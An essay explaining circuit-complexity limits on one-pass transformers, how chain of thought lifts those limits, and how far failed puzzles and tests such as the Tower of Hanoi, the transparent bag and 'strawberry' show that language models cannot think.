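Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. We get a list of swaps and have to say where each cup ends up.

| Swap | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Positions 1 and 2 | C B E D A |

The first and last swaps are the same instruction but move different cups, because which cups a swap moves depends on all the swaps before it. The order matters too. Doing the second swap before the first would leave the row as C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

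The obvious method takes n steps for n swaps. A transformer can't use it in a single forward pass if the list is long, because a longer list gives each layer more input but doesn't add layers.

A faster method combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, all at the same time. It then combines the results in pairs until only one is left. This takes seven rounds for 128 swaps, because 2⁷ = 128, and about 20 rounds for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. One pass could be enough for every list only if some other method kept the number of rounds from growing.

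### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

To find out whether such a method exists, researchers compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The *depth* of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

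The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with these gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some polynomial, such as n³, and each gate may read any number of inputs.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why one forward pass falls inside TC⁰. In each layer, a transformer compares tokens, averages information from them and transforms the result. If it stores each number in about log n bits for an input of n tokens (20 bits for a million tokens), a small circuit of fixed depth can do each of these steps. Averaging is the hardest because adding n numbers involves counting, which requires majority gates. Joining the circuits for all the layers keeps the depth fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

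TC⁰ is more powerful than it sounds, and includes multiplication, division and sorting. It also includes addition. We carry digits from right to left when we add, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check these possibilities in parallel, even without majority gates. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) are therefore mistaken when they write, in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, that a transformer of fixed depth can't add numbers with several digits in one pass.

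### Why the cups are probably too hard

Some long lists of instructions are easy for a shallow circuit. If we turn a dial with 60 positions many times, we can find its final position by adding up the turns in any order.

Counting also helps a little with the cups. Five cups have 120 possible orders, half of which require an even number of swaps and half an odd number. A circuit that counts the swaps can therefore rule out 60 orders, but it still has to determine which of the other 60 is correct.

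Researchers remove this clue by using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. These form a group called A5. The *word problem* of A5 is to find the combined effect of a list of n of these rearrangements. A random guess is right one time in 60.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any problem in a larger class called NC¹, which allows the depth of a circuit to grow in proportion to log n. Roughly, his proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. Suppose we do a rearrangement *a*, then another, *b*, then undo *a*, then undo *b*. If we leave out *a* and its undoing, *b* and its undoing cancel, and if we leave out *b* and its undoing, *a* cancels in the same way. Because the order of shuffles matters, doing all four steps may leave the cups in a new order, whereas the same steps on the dial would always cancel. The sequence therefore works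 like an AND gate, and by nesting such sequences we can imitate any circuit in NC¹.

So if shallow circuits could solve the word problem of A5, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most experts believe they can't, but nobody had proved this by September 2026, when *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) listed it as the only unproved assumption behind its results.

### What is proved and what is assumed

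We can prove a limit for a weaker kind of transformer, which stores each number with a fixed number of bits however long the input is. One pass of such a transformer falls inside AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ but without majority gates. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of 1s, so this kind of transformer can't keep track of whether a light is on or off through an unlimited number of switch flips in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most researchers instead let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, because a network with a fixed number can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text.

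Proving that circuits can't do something is notoriously difficult. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) recounts that even for AC⁰ circuits of depth three, nobody improved the best lower bounds for about four decades, until an OpenAI paper did in 2026. AI systems have since proved several related results, but neither of the following two separates TC⁰ from NC¹. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more than n gates, but TC⁰ allows far more. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof that some easily defined algebraic expressions are hard to calculate, but that proof doesn't show how deep a circuit must be to follow the cups.

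We should also be careful about relying on what experts believe. Many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that every method for solving 3SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster method, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). A critic who relies on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹ is relying on something many experts believe but nobody has yet proved.

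Even if the assumption is true, it applies only to lists of unlimited length. For any fixed length, a big enough shallow circuit can solve the problem by storing every answer, like Block's machine. Combining swaps in pairs doesn't require many layers either. A million swaps take about 20 rounds, so if each round took three layers, 60 layers would be enough. The theorem implies that every fixed network fails once lists get long enough, but those lists may be longer than any a user is likely to type into a large network.

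### Writing down the running result

A chain of thought removes the limit in a simple way. Suppose the model writes the new order of the cups after every swap:

1. It reads the starting order and the first swap, and writes "B A C D E".
2. It runs again, finds the order it has just written and the second swap, and writes "B C A D E".
3. It continues in this way until it has used every swap.
4. It copies the last order as its answer.

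No step gets harder as the list gets longer. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the model only has to handle 1,200 combinations of an order and a swap. Each pass is still shallow, but there are now at least n passes, and each depends on the one before.

A very short chain doesn't help much. Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the model may write only ten tokens, each 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can test them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) uses the general result that chains whose length grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length stay inside TC⁰.

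Longer chains add much more. To describe how much, researchers compare the model with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing one symbol at a time on an endless tape.

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All those a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, and none that need much more than n² |
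| Any polynomial, such as n³ | Exactly those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | All those any Turing machine can solve |

A transformer has no tape, so the proofs have to show how it can simulate a Turing machine without one. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the main idea, which is to have the model write down, for every step, which symbol the machine would write and which way it would move. The model adds up the moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back to the machine's last visit to that position and reads the symbol it wrote there.

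Some of these proofs use a simplified form of attention, but a 2026 result covers unlimited chains with the form that real models use. Real chains are finite because models have a maximum context length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) also proves that no fixed budget allows enough steps for every problem. Some problems, for example, can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. Mathematicians proved a similar limit for ordinary computers in 1965.

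Some models carry out the intermediate steps by feeding their internal vectors back into the network instead of writing text. Xu and Sato show that this can take fewer rounds, because a set of vectors can hold many partial results at once, which the method of combining swaps in pairs requires.

These results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and training may not find it. They also don't show that a model thinks. An ordinary laptop can run any algorithm with enough memory, and most people don't believe that laptops think. But the results do rule out the objection that a transformer's fixed depth prevents a language model from carrying out long calculations, unless the model has to answer in one pass.

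### What happens when researchers erase the chain

He and colleagues asked what a trained model can do if someone deletes its chain of thought just before it answers. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For the word problem of A5, the ceiling on long inputs is almost exactly 1 in 60, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. They prove three theorems:

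- *Necessity.* If we replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on what it said, such as filler words, the model's accuracy can't be higher than the ceiling.
- *Depth.* No shallow circuit can write chains that closely resemble those of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model is always right and the ceiling is 1 in 60, the circuit's chains can overlap with the model's by less than 2%.
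- *Locality.* Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the chain as accurately as the model does.

All three follow from the fact that a fixed number of passes, one after another, is still a circuit of fixed depth. The theorems hold for any training method, whether or not the chain states the model's real reasons.

He and colleagues then trained small transformers on the word problem of A5. Networks that wrote out the running result were right every time on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the running result with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

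The limit on circuits explains only part of this result. Four-layer networks that learned to answer without a chain could follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, while two-layer networks managed about 8 and eight-layer networks about 110. So when a four-layer network that had learned to use a chain fell to chance on a list of only eight, the cause was that it had never learned to do without the chain, not that it had too few layers.

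Training also failed to find some methods that the theorems allow. Networks trained to write down only some of the running results, such as every second one, stayed at chance, although combining two rearrangements in one pass should be easy. He and colleagues write that all their results are exactly what the theorems predict. That claim is too strong, because the theorems set an upper limit on accuracy but don't predict that a network will reach it.

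Larger models show the same difference between what a design allows and what training produces. The researchers gave the A5 problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the rearrangements as rotations of an object. With its full chain, the largest model was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. Without the chain, none of the models scored above 3% at any length. But they did just as badly on a problem equivalent to the dial with 60 positions. Shallow circuits can solve that problem at any length, so the limit on circuits can't explain the models' failure on it.

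He and colleagues also tested four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, though they still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. The same change lowered the largest model's accuracy by 69 and 82 points on two years of the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

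Shuffling the sentences of the chain made almost no difference, but shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing everything. This makes sense if the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Given just the first half of its chains on one AIME, the largest model got 33% of the problems right, and the answer already appeared in 38% of those half-chains.

These experiments show that the models use what they write, but not how much of the loss is unavoidable. Nobody knows the limit on how many ordinary mathematics problems a model can solve in one pass, and a different model might solve more than these did.

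### Does thought require solving these problems?

A critic may have a complete proof that a network can't follow long lists of swaps in one pass. To conclude that the network lacks the architecture required for thought, she still needs the premise that anything that thinks can follow such lists in one pass.

People can't do it at a glance either. If we showed someone a list of 40 swaps for half a second and asked for the final order, she would have to guess. We wouldn't conclude that she can't think, or even that she wasn't thinking when she guessed. With more time, she could follow the swaps one by one, perhaps moving cups or writing down each order. A language model with a chain of thought also gets more time and a place to write.

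The critic may point out that a person can follow the swaps in her head for several minutes without writing anything, because activity in her brain keeps affecting later activity. In an ordinary transformer, the results of one pass can affect later passes only by way of the text. The network may also store calculations, but it could repeat these from the same text. To deny on this basis that a transformer has the architecture required for thought, the critic has to argue that a thinker's intermediate results must stay inside the thinker. But a woman who can multiply large numbers only on paper is still thinking while she does so.

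She could instead say that a single pass doesn't think, and that only the repeated process might. That may be true, but it is a claim about one part of the system. We still say that people think, even though no half-second of brain activity could contain a long proof. A single pass may also be enough for a short transition between thoughts, such as the inference from "it rained" to "the street is wet", which doesn't get longer as n grows.

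Thinking also can't require the ability to solve every problem. A dog that expects a walk could never follow 40 swaps, however much time it had. Every person has problems she could never finish, however long she lived, and other problems have no algorithm. A critic could much more plausibly require only that a thinker be able to build on its own conclusions, but a model does this when it writes down a running result and uses it.

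The theorems are more useful for narrower denials. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a transformer released in 2026 that gives its answer in one pass, without a chain of thought. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, Jev can't reliably solve the A5 problem for lists of every length, and further training wouldn't change that. If it gave the right answer to an extremely long list, we would have reason to think it had guessed or had seen the answer before. That would justify denying that it had worked out that answer, but it wouldn't show that Jev has no beliefs or never makes an inference.

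### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers have tried to prove the much broader claim that no computer could match a human mind. The best-known argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence about numbers that it can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct this sentence, which in effect means "this system does not prove this sentence".

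The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this theorem in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. In outline:

1. Suppose a computer program could produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can come to know.
2. This program would correspond to a consistent formal system, so it couldn't prove the system's Gödel sentence.
3. The mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
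4. So no such program exists.

The third step is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system itself can usually prove this conditional statement. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician also has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. A system that captured everything a mathematician could know would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way to tell whether it was consistent. Even experts can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

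People have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, although the rest of us can see that it is true.

A machine can also reason about a formal system from outside, which according to the argument only people can do. Aaronson describes how Jeffrey Ketchersid used agents running Anthropic's Claude to show that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine the value of a particular number, BB(335). Gödel's theorem still applies to the machine, but nobody has shown that people are exempt from it.

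If Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown that human mathematicians aren't computers, but not that computers don't think. That further conclusion would require every thinker to recognise truths that no program could prove. Most people have never considered a Gödel sentence, and neither has a one-year-old who looks for a ball behind the sofa, yet they all think.

### Is it too hard to build a mind by learning?

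In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues published a different kind of proof. They imagine an engineer who has perfect machine learning methods and as many examples of human behaviour as she wants. She needs a program that responds to situations as a person might, and it only has to do noticeably better than chance. They argue that no efficient method can reliably find such a program, because a method that did could also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They conclude that current systems, however impressive, are not close to human cognition.

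Their proof relies on an unproved assumption related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. P ≠ NP was not among the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026, and Root.cz notes that November's algebraic result doesn't imply it. But nearly all experts believe it, so the lack of a proof isn't the main difficulty.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A learning problem counts as intractable if some possible patterns of behaviour are too hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn than the hardest ones. Similarly, there may be no efficient method for solving every possible timetable problem, but schools still produce timetables because real problems have structure that makes them easier to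 solve. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Their argument is also about the difficulty of *finding* a program that behaves like a person. If someone found one by luck, or through a much longer search, we couldn't use the theorem to determine whether it could think. The theorem also doesn't rule out a system that thinks but behaves very differently from us, because imitating people is harder than having a few beliefs and drawing conclusions from them.

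## When does failing a test show that the capacity is missing?

The proved limits mostly concern very long problems, but many language models have also failed at tasks that look easy, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". People often conclude that a system that can't do this can't really be thinking when it writes an essay.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues compare this reasoning to a tutor's. A student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument the robustness strategy:

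1. If a system has a capacity C, it should succeed at every type of task for which C is enough.
2. It fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Failing a test should only make us less confident that a system has C, and how much less depends on how often a system with C would fail anyway. Suppose we think a model has a 50% chance of having C, and that a system without C would fail a certain question 90% of the time. If a system with C would fail it 30% of the time, one failure should lower our confidence to 25%. If the question is so confusing that a system with C would fail it 80% of the time, one failure should lower our confidence only to 47%.

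### Competence and performance

The first premise is false of people if it is taken as a strict rule. Someone who can add will sometimes get a sum wrong because she is tired or misreads a digit. Her performance then falls short of her competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers in 2020 to apply it when they compare people with machines. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied it to language models in 2024. They suggested that a model may have an ability but fail to show it because the task makes extra demands, the model has too little computation available, or another internal mechanism interferes.

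A language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may still be able to count. The program that prepares the text may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a vector for each of these tokens, not for each letter. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a problem with perception. Someone who had only heard the word might also get the number wrong, even if she could count.

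We can test this explanation by putting spaces between the letters, so that each letter becomes its own token. If the model then counts correctly, it could count all along. If it still fails, tokenization wasn't the only problem.

The distinction between capacity and performance makes it too easy to defend a model if we can blame every failure on performance without testing that explanation. A defender should say what interfered with the model's performance and predict that the model will succeed once researchers remove it.

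### Mistakes that people also make

People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They know the Ark was Noah's, but the question sounds so familiar that they don't notice the wrong name. Early and smaller language models often made this mistake too.

Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when someone changed the riddle so that the *mother* had died in the crash, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

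Few people would make the mistake about the surgeon, but it may have a similar cause to the Moses illusion. In both cases, a familiar question may bring up a familiar answer before anything checks the details. We don't conclude from the Moses illusion that people can't reason, so the mistake about the surgeon doesn't show that a model can't reason.

The mistake may still show that the model checks details less reliably than people do. People who know the story can usually find the trick if we warn them that the question contains one. If a model made the same mistake after a warning, and on unfamiliar questions too, we could no longer excuse it by comparing it to the Moses illusion.

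### Questions the model has already seen

Like the student in the tutor's example, a language model may have memorised the answers, because its training data can contain the questions that researchers later use to test it. Outsiders can rarely check for this problem, called contamination, because most developers keep their training data secret.

There are sometimes clues in models' scores that they saw the test problems during training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. People did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests that those were slightly easier, but the models did worse on them. One explanation is that the older problems were in the training data.

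Researchers can avoid some contamination by writing new tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 did as well as people on published false-belief tasks like the story about Maxi's chocolate, but critics suspected it had memorised them. For another study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

It is hard to say how new a question has to be. If we only change Maxi's name, a model could still rely on the old story. But people also learn from similar problems, and we don't deny that a student understands algebra just because she practised it before the exam. A critic who attributes a success to memorisation should say how different a problem would have to be to rule that out.

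Contamination can also make a model look less capable than it is. If the surgeon riddle appears thousands of times in a model's training data, a slightly altered version tests both whether the model can avoid repeating the usual answer and whether it can reason about families. An unfamiliar question about families would test the reasoning more fairly.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to avoid some of these problems. They could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a program could check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

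They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and versions of them that answered without a chain of thought. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. They also started to write shorter chains of thought near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

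Even when the researchers put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. Claude also made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but after fewer than 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle with ten, so a system that had fully grasped the method should get equally far in both.

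Shojaee and colleagues concluded only that these models fail to develop *generalisable* reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity, but many readers took the results as proof that the models can't reason.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the experimenters had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Lawsen later said that the reply was meant as a joke, and The Decoder reported that it contains many mistakes. Its objections still need to be judged separately.

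Lawsen was right about River Crossing, another of the puzzles. Several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more actor-agent pairs, but *The Illusion of Thinking* originally counted the models' failures on these impossible versions. The revised paper leaves them out and reports that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

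In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model could get 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which the Apple team had used for three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of moves wasn't what made the puzzle hard.

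Lawsen's other main objection was that a long solution might not fit into the model's answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, so this can't explain failures with eight. Lawsen also suggested that models stop early to avoid long answers. But Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, which stopping early doesn't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

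When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all their programs worked, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows the models could state the method, but they may have remembered it, since many textbooks contain such a program.

### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

A model may know a method and still make mistakes carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost always right at the first step, but within 15 steps it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

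If mistakes were equally likely at every step, a model that solved five disks 99% of the time would still solve eight disks about 92% of the time. The models did far worse, so they must have made mistakes more often as the task got longer. Sinha and colleagues found the same in their task. When researchers inserted wrong answers into the earlier conversation, ordinary models also made more mistakes, but reasoning models didn't.

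Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation based on the transformer's design. Attention has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones, and it does so slightly inaccurately. The inaccuracies add up over a long text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. The resulting formula has two parameters, the amount of noise r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it simplifies to:

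accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the number of steps. The table compares this formula, using an invented value of 0.0001 for r, with a constant 1% chance of a mistake per move.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with constant errors | Accuracy with accumulating noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

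Accumulating noise therefore produces nearly perfect results on small puzzles and a sudden collapse on larger ones, without any change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. One task was the Tower of Hanoi with randomly numbered disks and a simple rule for choosing each move, so the models didn't have to find a strategy.

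The formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit once the prompt made the model use one particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, noise isn't the whole explanation, and inconsistent methods might also explain why Claude got further with ten disks than with twelve.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sudden collapses on nine puzzles for a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a system that really reasons should get worse gradually, whereas one that matches patterns should collapse. But they calculate that a small, constant chance of error leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.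 We therefore can't use a sudden collapse to determine which kind of system we are looking at.

Models can also get much further if something corrects their mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into single moves. For each move, they asked a model repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winner needs a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 100 million. Their system made more than a million moves without an error. But the researchers divided up the task themselves, so this shows that a model can apply a method reliably with help, not that it can find one.

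The puzzle results are good evidence that the 2025 models lost track of long procedures and didn't always use one method consistently. But a person who makes 40 correct moves and then a mistake was presumably thinking during the first 40. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, supported the Apple team in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (*Communications of the ACM*), but he admitted that many people also fail with eight disks.

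### The transparent bag

The psychologist Tomer Ullman used a different kind of test in 2023, when GPT-3.5 had apparently learned to solve false-belief tasks. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that should reverse the answer. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In others she couldn't read, or had filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 often still answered that she believed there was chocolate inside.

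Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. He also argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. This makes sense if the successes all resemble published tests, because memorisation could explain them, but less sense if they are varied and new and so need another explanation.

In 2025, Pi and colleagues studied why models fail these altered tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the mistakes came from not realising that Sam can see what is inside a transparent bag. When Pi and colleagues spelled out such implications, models got many of the altered tasks right. A model that can work out what Sam believes once it knows what she sees may have some theory of mind, but lack the everyday knowledge needed to tell what she sees.

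A critic could reply that the extra sentence gives the answer away. If it mentions that Sam sees popcorn, a model could just repeat "popcorn". To rule this out, researchers could add that someone secretly replaced the popcorn with another food after Sam looked. A model that only repeats the last food mentioned would then get the answer wrong.

Ullman's results are good evidence that GPT-3.5's success on the standard tasks didn't come from a general understanding of belief. They are weak evidence about later models, and they don't show that GPT-3.5 had no thoughts. Children usually start passing false-belief tasks at around four, but a three-year-old who fails them still has beliefs about where her toys are.

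### Language without thought

Some critics argue that such failures follow a pattern. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish *formal* linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from *functional* linguistic competence (using the language to do things in the world). Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people.

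In people, these abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Some patients lose almost all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. In brain scans, the areas that respond to sentences respond little to sums. Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had largely acquired formal competence but were still unreliable at functional tasks.

This is a good reason not to infer thought from fluent writing. But it doesn't show that a fluent system lacks thought, since most people have both abilities. The evidence that a system lacks thought comes from the failures of particular models, and later models might not fail in the same ways. The brain scans don't show that later models will fail too, because a network trained to predict text could develop abilities that the brain's language areas don't have. Text contains proofs and arguments, and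 a network may predict them better if it learns to follow them.

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might acquire functional competence through special training, separate modules or connections to other tools. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason. Their later successes are therefore consistent with the distinction between formal and functional competence, but refute any claim based on it that language models could never reason.

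### Success at hard problems

Language models have also succeeded at tasks that most people find very hard. Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2025 models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition with advanced problems in algebra, geometry and number theory.

The competition sets new problems each year, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, though the models had probably learned from many similar problems.

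The result is good evidence that some models can reason through difficult problems, at least in the sense of producing steps that support a conclusion. A critic can still deny that this is thought, perhaps because the models aren't alive, but she can't argue that language models fail at everything that needs sustained reasoning.

In the same year, other models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, even when the prompt contained a method for solving it. The abilities of these systems can therefore be very uneven. We usually expect someone who can solve advanced problems in mathematics to be able to follow a simple method she has been given, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They needn't in a language model, so we can infer less about its other abilities from one failure than we could about a person's.

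### When a failure is good evidence

A failure counts for more if someone predicted it from a hypothesis about the system's architecture, because after a model fails we can nearly always think of something it might lack. A good prediction also specifies where the model should succeed. The theorem about shuffled cups does this by setting a limit for the cups but not for the dial. If noise and pattern matching would both cause a sudden collapse, observing a collapse doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

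The failure should also persist when researchers remove incidental obstacles, for example by putting spaces between letters, leaving out impossible puzzles or explaining what a transparent bag is. These changes must not give away the answer, and researchers should make the same changes when they test people.

If the claim is about a whole type of system, the failure has to persist after scaling and retraining. In Sinha and colleagues' task, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of increasingly long Tower of Hanoi puzzles without help. Such improvements count against blaming a design that the later models share, though they don't show that the earlier models had the ability. A failure that has lasted through several generations is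 better evidence that the design is at fault, but without a proof that the design can't succeed, the next model still might.

Finally, systems we already accept as thinkers shouldn't fail the test in the same way. This rules out the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi and false-belief tasks as tests of whether something thinks at all. A better test would look for an ability that even dogs and one-year-olds have, such as giving up an expectation when it turns out to be wrong. If researchers predicted from a network's structure that it could never do this, and it then failed on every subject, in every format and at every size they could train, that would be strong evidence that it lacked a capacity all familiar thinkers share. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and the mistake about the transparent bag are much weaker evidence.

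## Can facts about the mechanism show that there is no thought?

Some critics believe that how a language model works is enough to rule out thought, even if the model hasn't failed any test. They argue that it can't be thinking because it multiplies grids of numbers, called matrices, to predict the next token. Gary Marcus, in a remark that Cappelen and Dever quote, called large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids".

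### "It just predicts the next word"

A critic who shows that a model predicts tokens and concludes that it *only* predicts tokens commits what Cappelen and Dever call the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is only a basketball player. Likewise, a hundred-dollar bill is a piece of dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

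Millière and Buckner call much the same mistake the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). An example would be concluding that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. They accept that an argument of this kind could work if the critic also showed that such a system *can't* have the capacity in question. Pointing out that a network multiplies matrices doesn't show this, because networks that do so can add numbers or keep track of an Othello board, depending on the numbers in the matrices. The theorem about shuffled cups comes closer because it does rule out a capacity, but one much narrower than thought.

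Saying that a model predicts the next token does not show that it lacks thought. It describes the model's task but not its method, and a simple task can lead to complicated methods. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further and argues that people are predictors too, of what they will sense next. That argument depends on a particular theory of the brain, but even if the theory is false, next-token prediction does not rule out thought.

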